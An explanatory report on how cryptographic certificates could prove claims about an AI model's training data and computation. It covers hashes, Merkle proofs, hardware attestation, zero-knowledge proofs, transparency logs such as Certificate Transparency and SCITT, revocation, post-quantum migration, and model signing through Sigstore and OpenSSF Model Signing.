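# Cryptographic training certificates for AI models: how they could be issued, stored and verified

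## What a training certificate is and who handles it

A training certificate is a cryptographically checkable statement about how a particular AI model was trained. It can cover which data the developer used, which procedure the training followed, or how much computation it took. Researchers have proposed such certificates for copyright disputes, software security, scientific publishing and agreements between states.

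A developer might claim, "we trained these weights only on this dataset." The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Even if the developer publishes both the weights and the dataset, an outsider cannot confirm the claim, because the weights file does not list the documents used in training. Inspecting the dataset does not help either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer may have trained on a different dataset from the one it shows. Statistical tests known as membership inference attacks can estimate whether a model was trained on a given document, but checking the word "only" would mean testing every document outside the dataset.

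The stranger could repeat the training and compare the results. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider this impractical because of the computation it takes and the number and variety of models to check. Training also involves random choices, and unless the developer recorded them all, a second run will generally end at different weights.

Users therefore have to rely on what the developer tells them. Many models on public hubs come with a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) observes that users must take the card at face value, since nothing prevents the publisher from lying. The largest developers often say nothing at all. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on disclosure, the average score fell from 58 to 40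 out of 100 in a year, and training data and training computation were among the most opaque subjects. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI have no figure for training computation, including many of the newest leading models.

Outsiders' estimates of training computation may be far off. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people commonly overestimate the computation used to train the company's Claude models, and that most of those released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier called that number a starting point for regulation, so whether a model exceeds it can matter legally, but the public has no way to check.

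One remedy already in use is to give a trusted evaluator inside access. The nonprofit METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must trust METR's judgement. A certificate is meant to let them check one narrow claim themselves without the developer revealing confidential information.

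### An earlier statement of the problem

Reuel and colleagues distinguished assessment (finding out what data a developer used) from verification (confirming or refuting a stated claim, given a model and a dataset). They found no way for a developer to prove that it had spent the computation needed to train a model. A 2023 protocol for proving training data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, required the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code. The protocol could miss small additions of harmful data, and it did not suit reinforcement learning, in which much of the data is generated only during training.

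They also sketched a possible solution for audits. An auditor would examine a model running inside protected hardware, the hardware would produce a certificate, and a public registry would store it. Users could later compare that certificate with one attached to each answer they received. They left open what a registry of changing models should store and how anyone would verify the entries. Parts of this list now have prototypes. For example, Liu and Sharma have tested their system on training runs of up to two billion parameters.

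### Statement, evidence, binding

A training certificate consists of a statement, evidence for it, and a binding to one exact set of weights. Without the binding, a developer could get a truthful certificate for a small, harmless model and then attach it to a different one.

The developer trains the model and makes the claim. The issuer, which may be the developer, an auditor or a chip, signs or proves the claim. The verifier checks it, and could be a user, the hub that hosts the model, a regulator or a foreign government. A hub or a public log usually stores the certificate.

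The weakest useful claim a certificate can make is that these are the weights a particular company released. This protects users against a swapped or tampered file. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that it gives no information about how the company produced the model. Still, all the other claims depend on it.

A developer can claim that a given item was in the training data (inclusion) or that it was not (exclusion). Exclusion claims might cover a newspaper's articles, or the questions of a benchmark on which the developer later reports a score. Exclusion is much harder to prove because it requires a complete list of the training data. A developer that trains on some documents but leaves them off the list can still prove that the list does not contain them. If the check uses exact matching, it also can't rule out a copy of the file with a single comma changed.

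A procedure claim covers the algorithm, its settings, or a constraint on training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree (a simple model built from branching questions) under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the data.

A developer in an ownership dispute wants to show that it used at least a certain amount of computation, while a regulator enforcing a threshold wants to know that the developer did not exceed it. The record of one training run cannot establish that upper limit, because an earlier, unrecorded run may have contributed. Establishing it requires compute accounting, which compares the computation that certificates cover with everything the developer's declared chips could have done.

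### The cryptographic tools

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The hash of a weights file therefore identifies those exact weights.

A **commitment** is a published fingerprint that fixes data in advance while keeping it secret. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later produce different data that matches it (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A common method is to hash the data together with a secret random number. If the data were hashed alone, anyone who guessed it could confirm the guess by hashing it.

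A **Merkle root** is one hash that summarises many items. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, with hashes `hA`, `hB`, `hC` and `hD`. The developer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

`hAB = H(hA, hB)`
`hCD = H(hC, hD)`
`root = H(hAB, hCD)`

To prove that C belongs to the set, the developer supplies C, `hD` and `hAB`. The verifier computes `hC`, then `hCD`, then the root, and compares that root with the published one. The verifier does not see A or B. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the set. For a billion documents, it needs about thirty hashes.

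To prove that an item is missing from a list, the list must be sorted, so that the proof can show the two adjacent entries the item would fall between. Showing them would reveal information about those entries, so Meiklejohn and colleagues compute each item's position with a secret key, prove that the position is correct, and store only commitments there.

A **digital signature** shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact file. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statements in it are true.

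**Remote attestation** is a report, signed by a piece of hardware, of which software that hardware is running. It is usually used with an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) sets out the checks for certificates about a model's answers. The verifier traces the device's key to the manufacturer's published root certificate, checks the signature on the report, and compares the reported software with a known-good version. The verifier then checks the hashes of the model's weights and the answer. For a training certificate, these would be replaced by the hashes of the input data and the resulting weights.

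A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. An honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. A developer might prove the statement "I know a dataset that matches this commitment, and this training program turns it into weights with this hash." In the non-interactive form, the developer produces the proof once and any number of verifiers can check it.

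### Four kinds of evidence

A Merkle root of a dataset does not by itself show that a model was trained on that dataset. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that their proofs of inclusion and exclusion are meaningful only if the commitment matches the data the developer actually used. Showing that match requires further evidence, and each kind of evidence requires the verifier to trust something different.

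The cheapest kind of certificate is a statement signed by the developer. The verifier must trust the developer to be honest and to keep its signing keys secure. A signed statement is still better than an unsigned model card, because if it is false, the signature is lasting proof that the developer made it.

A hardware report shifts the verifier's trust to the chip's manufacturer, the design of the enclave and the software running inside it. The verifier also has to believe that nobody has physically tampered with the chip. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2025 that tests had found many potential vulnerabilities in enclaves on ordinary processors, and that enclaves on AI chips had received little independent testing.

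A developer can instead keep a record of the run, with hashes of the data batches and of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and let someone replay part of it by running selected steps again to see whether they give the recorded result. If a verifier replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that *k* false steps all go undetected is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, a developer who falsifies 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of going undetected, but one who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance. The verifier must trust that the developer could not predict which steps would be selected, and that whoever replays them is competent and honest. Liu and Sharma add a fingerprint of the weights at every step to make small cheats harder. Their practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify an obfuscated program running on its own machines.

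A mathematical proof requires the least trust in people. The verifier relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, the proof software and, in some systems, the honesty of whoever generated the public starting data. The drawback is the amount of computation required. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no proof system that had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times, and in September 2026 Liu and Sharma still judged the methods usually too slow to be practical.

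Even a perfect proof of training covers only what happens once the files enter the run. It doesn't show whether a newspaper licensed those files or how they were cleaned and filtered beforehand. Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines are not fully verifiable at that earlier stage.

### The life of one certificate

Suppose a company trains a model on a licensed newspaper archive and wants to prove that it used nothing else. It first commits to the archive by computing a Merkle root over it and publishing the root. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends placing dataset hashes in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed, before training starts. The company then cannot quietly rewrite its list. For reinforcement learning, it would have to commit to new data as it appears.

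During training, the company or its hardware records what happens, in as much detail as the chosen evidence requires. When the run ends, the issuer hashes the final weights, combines the hash with the statement and the dataset commitment, and signs the result or generates a proof. The company publishes the certificate beside the model, in a public log, or both. Signatures have established formats for publication, but Balan and colleagues knew of no standard in 2025 for distributing zero-knowledge proofs outside particular ecosystems, such as certain blockchains.

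A user who downloads the model hashes the weights, compares the result with the certificate and checks the signature or proof. In ZkAudit, a design that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can then ask new questions about that data, even years later, and receive a proof with each answer. For example, a rival newspaper that suspects copying could ask whether the data includes its articles.

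Some certificates will turn out to be wrong. A thief may steal a signing key, researchers may break an enclave, or the archive may contain articles that the newspaper had no right to license. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, largely avoids revoking keys because the credential that ties a key to a person typically expires after ten minutes, and a log keeps the evidence of the signature. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but if a validly signed statement was false, someone still has to publish a withdrawal and verifiers have to look for it.

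Certificate schemes differ mainly in who issues the certificate, what it proves, where it is kept, who can check it, and how much computation it requires. The developer issues an ordinary model card and the hub stores it, but the card contains no proof that a reader could check. Computation should be measured separately for the developer and the verifier. In the dataset scheme that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, while proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds. Checking by full retraining would require about as much computation from the verifier as the original run.

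## Web certificate logs as a model for storage and revocation

A user who finds a training certificate beside a model cannot tell from it whether the developer gave someone else a different certificate or has since withdrawn this one. Websites had a similar problem earlier. A website's certificate is a signed statement, issued by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. Browsers use it to tell a real bank's site from an impostor's. Until the early 2010s, a domain's owner had no reliable way to find out which certificates the authorities had issued in its name.

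In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, for google.com, let someone intercept the Gmail connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the public. The false google.com certificate came to light in late August, when Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user. Chrome had a built-in list of Google's genuine keys, a protection that few other domains had. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

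Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Certificate Transparency to this breach. Google engineers published the scheme in 2013. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public transparency logs, and domain owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Sigstore's log does the same for software signatures, and a log of training certificates could use the same structure.

### How an operator proves what is in a log

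The operator of a transparency log keeps the entries in a Merkle tree. To append a certificate, the operator hashes it, adds the hash to the end of the list of hashes and recalculates the root. The operator then publishes a signed tree head, a short message containing the number of entries, the root and the time. Anyone who saves the tree head has a fingerprint of everything in the log at that moment.

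An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. Take eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, with hashes `h0` to `h7`, and write `h67` for the hash of `h6` and `h7` together. To prove that entry 5 is present, the operator supplies `h4`, `h67` and `h0123`. The verifier hashes entry 5 to get `h5` and then computes:

`h45 = H(h4, h5)`
`h4567 = H(h45, h67)`
`root = H(h0123, h4567)`

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, entry 5 is in the log. The hashes in each pair must be in the correct order, which the entry's number determines. In binary, 5 is 101. Read from right to left, the digits give the supplied hash's position in each successive pair, with 1 meaning left and 0 meaning right.

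The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof contains about 30 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, it takes up only about 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose a user saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and it now has eight:

`old root = H(h0123, h45)`
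`new root = H(h0123, H(h45, h67))`

The operator supplies `h0123`, `h45` and `h67`, and the user recomputes both roots. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, no single value of `h0123` would produce both roots, and the proof would fail.

Web browsers usually check a signed promise instead of an inclusion proof. A website needs its certificate at once, so the log operator returns a promise to add it to the log, typically within 24 hours. Few developers need to release a model within seconds of certifying it, so a model hub could wait for the inclusion proof.

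### False entries and split views

Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that Certificate Transparency lets a domain's owner detect a false certificate and hold the authority that issued it to account. It does not guarantee that a logged certificate is good, so someone has to check the logs. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that the authority Symantec had issued without permission during a test. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a widely used internet address service at 1.1.1.1, disclosed that a Croatian authority had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for that address, beginning in February 2024. Cloudflare had not noticed them sooner, although the evidence was public.

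A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log, showing one user a tree that contains a false certificate and everyone else a tree without it. Each version has a valid signature and valid inclusion proofs, so a user who sees only one will not notice. But if two users compare tree heads of the same size and find different roots, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If the sizes differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce.

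Ordinary users rarely make such comparisons. Independent monitors download all the entries and look for suspicious ones. Other organisations can act as witnesses, signing a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. A verifier who insists on several witnesses' signatures is much harder to isolate. Chrome takes the simpler precaution of requiring promises from logs run by at least two different operators.

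A developer that ran its own log of training certificates could show a regulator one dataset commitment and a customer another. To prevent this, the log would need an outside operator, or witnesses the developer does not control.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model

Certificate Transparency became nearly universal because browser makers enforced it. From 2018, Chrome and Apple's software required new certificates to come with evidence of logging. An authority that refused would have been selling certificates that triggered browser warnings.

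Voluntary signing has a poor record by comparison. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite findings that publishers used the signing option on Hugging Face, a large model hub, for fewer than 2% of its models. The Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, also offered optional signatures, but its maintainers removed the feature. Few people had used it, and outsiders could not verify many of the signatures.

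Model hubs are the closest counterpart to browsers. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for starting with hubs rather than machine-learning frameworks, because the tools still change quickly. A hub could first show whether a model has a logged signature, and later refuse uploads without one. Requiring a certificate about training data or computation would be a much bigger step, since most existing models have none.

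A hub's refusal would not affect models that spread by other routes, and a compromised hub could skip the check. The software that loads the weights could repeat the check on the user's own machine, although users can remove it if the software is open source. When a closed model runs only on its developer's servers, the user receives no weights to hash, so a large customer or a regulator with power over the developer would have to demand a certificate.

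Web and training certificates differ more fundamentally in who can spot a false entry. A domain's owner can spot a certificate it didn't request, and a company can spot a model that an impostor published under its name. But a developer may sign its own training certificate, and if it lies, there is no separate owner to notice. A newspaper can read a logged statement that a model saw none of its articles and be unable to tell whether it is true.

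The entry is useful if a leak or lawsuit later reveals the real dataset, because the developer can't deny having made its claim or backdate it. Monitors could also find some contradictions in the log itself, such as two certificates that name the same weights but different complete datasets.

### SCITT, a general standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended this kind of log to hold signed statements about any product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer signs a statement that identifies the issuer and the subject, which could be a particular model. The log operator checks the signature, applies a published registration policy, appends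 the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the statement is in the log, and anyone with the operator's public key can check it offline.

For training certificates, an operator could use the registration policy to reject statements that lack a hash of the weights or a dataset commitment. SCITT requires the operator to log the policy and to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks. These checks would not prove that the developer used the dataset it named.

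A developer can submit just a hash if the statement is too large or too sensitive to send. Even so, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an observer who combines the log with related databases might learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. For an AI developer, that could reveal how often it finishes a training run. Birkholz and colleagues also note that issuers can register some statements and hold back others, so a clean record in the log may be incomplete.

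When Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore for their design in 2025, SCITT was at an early stage and its developers did not consider it ready for production. SCITT's architecture became a Proposed Standard, the IETF's entry level for standards, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, a companion specification for submitting statements and fetching receipts was in the editors' queue in early July. The page also lists 14 related drafts. Several are about AI, with topics such as logging agents' actions, recording a model's refusals and meeting transparency duties under the EU's AI Act, but none has a title about model training. SCITT therefore offers a standard envelope for a training certificate, but developers and verifiers would still have to agree on what the certificate contains.

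### Withdrawing a certificate

A certificate authority can revoke a website's certificate early, for example after a thief steals the site's key. Authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, but these grew too large for browsers to download routinely. Authorities then offered an online service that browsers could query about a single certificate, which slowed connections and revealed to the authority which sites a person visited. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise an outage at one authority would have cut people off from thousands of sites. This was a serious security flaw, since an attacker who could intercept a connection could usually block the query as well.

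Chrome largely abandoned these online checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, closed its query service in 2025. Browser makers now send out compact lists of revocations, and the industry is shortening certificate lifetimes so that a bad certificate expires sooner. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

Short lifetimes suit a web server that can renew its certificate automatically, but a training certificate describes a past event, and the model may sit on a disconnected disk for years. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a signature may stop verifying after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid. A registry could instead issue a separate, short-lived statement that nobody has withdrawn the certificate, and renew that statement every week. People load new models much less often than they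 open web pages, so a verifier could stop when there is no recent status statement, which browser makers felt unable to do.

Suppose a thief steals a developer's signing key on 1 June and the developer notices on 20 June. If verifiers rejected everything signed with that key, they would throw out years of genuine certificates. With a log, they can keep the certificates logged before 1 June and reject the rest, and the developer can reissue any genuine ones that were rejected. Verifiers have to use the log's date because a thief can write any date inside a certificate. If the developer doesn't know when the theft happened, it should use the earliest plausible date.

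A mislabelled dataset is harder to deal with because every signature remains valid. Suppose a company certifies a collection of books as licensed, several developers train on it, and a publisher then shows that some of the books were pirated. The statement "these weights came from this dataset" is still true, but "this dataset is licensed" is false. If the issuers signed the two statements separately, the company could withdraw the licence claim and leave the training records alone; otherwise, each developer has to replace its whole certificate.

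Someone also has to find the affected models. That is easy if their certificates openly include the dataset's Merkle root, but a developer that hid the root inside a commitment may be the only one who knows that its model is affected.

Under SCITT, an issuer that learns of a problem with a statement should register a new one with the same issuer and subject, which can supersede the old one. The old statement stays in the log, and an offline check of its receipt still succeeds without revealing the correction. Birkholz and colleagues' standard does not specify how to notify users. If the developer refuses to correct its claim, or has gone out of business, an auditor can register a contradictory statement about the same model, and verifiers must decide whom to believe.

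### Keeping a certificate valid for decades

A copyright case or a dispute between states might depend on a certificate that is twenty years old. By then the issuer's signature algorithm may be weak enough to break. Someone in 2046 could then forge a certificate dated 2026, and the signature alone would not distinguish it from a genuine one.

A trusted timestamp solves part of the problem by showing that the certificate existed before the algorithm failed. The timestamp usually relies on a signature too, so somebody has to renew it before that signature's algorithm fails. In a transparency log, one new signature can protect every earlier entry. Suppose a developer logs a certificate in 2026, and in 2029 the operator signs the current tree head with a stronger algorithm. If the old algorithm fails in 2035, a verifier can still check that the 2029 tree head covers the certificate. A forger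 cannot add an entry to that tree without changing its root or breaking the stronger signature. SCITT lets an operator issue a fresh receipt for an old statement under a new key and algorithm.

Hashes should stay secure for longer than signatures. Regenscheid (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, lists the common RSA and elliptic-curve signatures among the systems that quantum computers threaten, and expects a much smaller effect on hash functions. The dataset proofs that Meiklejohn and colleagues designed are an exception among hash-based records, because they also rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them efficiently. If a hash function did weaken, a developer would need the original data to compute new hashes, but may have deleted it for privacy or licensing reasons.

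Replacing signatures became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (algorithms meant to resist quantum computers) and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

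They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so the announcement does not establish whether anyone can forge the signatures on training certificates or what resources an attack would require. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so a verifier who wanted to trust only signatures logged before anyone knew of the weaknesses would not know what cutoff date to use.

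Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said that it had assessed the research results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance appears to cover Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new standards, but not the undisclosed weaknesses. NIST did not say that any older algorithm was broken.

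Outside experts disagree about how much to infer from the advice the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December about which algorithms operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the NSA had recommended larger keys in earlier guidance, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Hurst's objection is a good one, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The question is relevant to certificate logs because the examples in the SCITT standard use a signature type that developers usually pair with a 256-bit curve, although the format permits others.

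The NSA and two other US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Valsorda suggests that this wording could describe an attack that only a few organisations can afford. Such an attack could still threaten treaty certificates, because a government that wanted to forge one might be among those organisations.

NIST recommends switching now to its post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST's transition plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, and Soghoian reports that NIST intends to release a faster timetable. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures of 2,420 and 7,856 bytes. The increase is a nuisance for websites, which send several signatures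 with each new connection, but it is negligible beside a model file of many gigabytes. An issuer worried about long-term security could sign with both, because SLH-DSA relies on hash functions and would remain secure if someone broke the lattice problems behind ML-DSA.

Adding a new signature does not help if verifiers still accept the old kind on its own. Hurst warns of the same problem with websites, where an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root key exposes every browser that still trusts that key, even if the browser also trusts the replacement. Verifiers of training certificates would need a cut-off date, after which they accept an old signature only with proof, made with a newer algorithm, that the certificate was already in the log.

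## Signed model releases: Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing

The simplest statement a developer can put in a transparency log is that it released a particular set of model files. Tools for signing that statement already exist, and a few large companies use them.

The attacks that model signing addresses are already happening. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite impostors who uploaded models to Hugging Face under names resembling those of well-known organisations, more than a hundred cases of malware on the same hub, and 1,681 leaked access tokens. A thief with such a token could upload a malicious model in the owner's name, and users couldn't detect the change by looking at the weights.

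In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing library, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June it published the library's file format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The library signs through Sigstore by default, but also accepts ordinary keys and certificates.

### Signing and checking a model

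A model is usually a folder containing a configuration file, a tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers the model processes) and the weights, often split across several files. The signing tool hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would let users combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together.

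Next, the developer has to prove its identity. A person logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated pipeline uses a workload identity, which a cloud or build service assigns to the job. Either way, the login service returns a token. The tool generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to an identity such as release@example.com. Like a website's certificate, it only establishes identity and contains nothing about training.

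The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which is not needed again. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof. The tool packs the manifest, signature, certificate and proof into a small file, usually called `model.sig`, and the developer publishes it beside the model.

A user who downloads the model runs the same tool and enters the identity they expect. For IBM's Granite models, this is Granite.Preview@ibm.com, an account that logs in through IBM's identity service. The tool checks the certificate, the log proof and the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. When Red Hat deleted one configuration file from a signed model, the check failed. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the check still works after the short-lived certificate expires.

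The user must know the right identity in advance, because an impostor can get a certificate for their own email address and produce a valid signature with it. Developers also have to watch the log, as domain owners do, for signatures they didn't make. This monitoring is meant to expose a rogue insider who releases a model as if it came from the company.

### Inside the signature file

This is a shortened example of a signature file, with descriptions in place of the long encoded values:

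```
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": "(ties the public key to release@example.com)",
    "tlogEntries": "(log entry and inclusion proof)"
  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "payload": "(the statement shown below, encoded)",
    "signatures": "(signature over the statement)"
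  }
}
```

Decoding the payload gives the statement that the developer signed:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model", "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(model signature, version 1.0)",
  "predicate": {
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json", "digest": "19ab..." },
      { "name": "weights-1.safetensors", "digest": "e04f..." },
      { "name": "weights-2.safetensors", "digest": "52d8..." }
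    ]
  }
}
```

The digest under `subject` is a single hash for the whole model, which other documents can use to refer to the model. The `predicate` contains the claim about the model, which here is only a list of files. A developer could put a statement about training data in the same place.

Sigstore's default signature uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so Valsorda's suspicion about those curves applies to existing model signatures too.

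### What the hubs sign and display

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and check it. NVIDIA signs with its own key instead of a Sigstore login, and its instructions for checking a model do not involve a log. Users following them fetch NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model. An attacker who controlled NGC could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download would help guard against this.

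One of the signed models is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed it, so a successful check shows that NVIDIA released the files, but not whether Meta did.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs each uploaded model under the publisher's Kaggle identity, logs the signature and displays the model's status. Publishers have no extra work to do, but the signature offers little protection if someone takes over an account, because the attacker's uploads would also get valid signatures. The owner might learn of the takeover only from the log.

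Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* (September 2026) describes an older, optional system that lets publishers sign each update to a model's repository with a key they manage themselves. The hub marks signed updates "Verified" or "Unverified" and gives unsigned ones no status. Publishers used this option for fewer than 2% of models. In June 2026 the hub also began letting automated pipelines upload models using a workload identity (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). Publishers who switch no longer need to store an access token that could leak, but people who download their models still get no signature to check.

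A publisher can add its own `model.sig` file to a Hugging Face repository, as IBM does. IBM began signing its models starting with Granite 4.0, released in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). By 29 April 2026, it was signing the family's language, vision, speech, embedding and content-filtering models, according to IBM's *Granite* page. IBM still calls the signing feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing tools.

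In all these cases, enforcement is left to the user. Hugging Face still accepts unsigned models, and someone who downloads a signed model from NGC can run it without checking the signature.

### The time it takes to hash a large model

Hashing accounts for nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the library on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

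| Model | Size of files | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 167 s | 168 s |
| Falcon 180B | 334 GB | 266 s | 267 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

The tool splits large files into 1 GB chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel, and then hashes the list of results. Hashing time rises steeply once the files no longer fit in the server's memory, because the processors must wait for the disk. Signing adds about half a second, mostly for the exchange with Rekor.

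A developer can easily spare half an hour once per release, but the user has to hash the files again. Checking the signature then takes only about 6 milliseconds more. A company that wants to catch insiders altering its stored models would ideally repeat both steps every time it loads a model.

To make such frequent checks practical, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU, the chip that runs the model. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many at once, and combines the results into a Merkle root. GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Across the models and hash functions tested, the fastest GPU method was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor. Signing the result took 8.94 milliseconds.

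The highest figure overstates the practical gain because it is for SHA3, a hash function that the processor computed slowly. For SHA-256, which Meiklejohn and colleagues used and for which modern processors have special instructions, the speedup reached 30-fold on the main test GPU and 52-fold on a data-centre GPU. These speedups were also measured against sequential hashing. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14 GB model, larger than GPT2-XL, in 0.88 seconds without a GPU by processing chunks in parallel on a different machine.

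Sentry's more lasting advantage is that it checks weights as they load, even when they go from disk to GPU without passing through the main processor. But Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, and their software works only on NVIDIA GPUs. Sentry also hashes the weights as they are arranged in GPU memory, so its hashes will not match the file hashes in an ordinary OMS signature, and publishers would have to sign both.

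### Tampering before the signature

When Google announced the library, it said that users can trust a signed model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a strong assumption. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. If a company doesn't notice such sabotage, it will sign the sabotaged weights and every later signature check will succeed. The checks will also succeed for a model that a developer knowingly trained on pirated books.

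Someone can also alter the weights between training and signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible for this reason, and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after it has optimised and packaged the model, so its signature cannot reveal tampering during those steps. Anyone who later compresses or fine-tunes the model needs a new signature, because doing so changes the files.

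### Signed claims about data and training

CoSAI proposes that developers sign three kinds of claims about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, as signatures do now. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give its score on a benchmark. For example, a developer could sign a provenance claim that running a named script on a dataset with a given Merkle root produced the model with a given hash. A company could then automatically reject models trained on data it doesn't trust.

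The library does not yet support this. Sigstore's documentation for the October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1*, leaves even the contents of model cards for the future. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the details they hope to add. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean points out that the format can already hold other signed statements, such as a record of how the developer built the model and a list of the datasets and earlier models that went into it.

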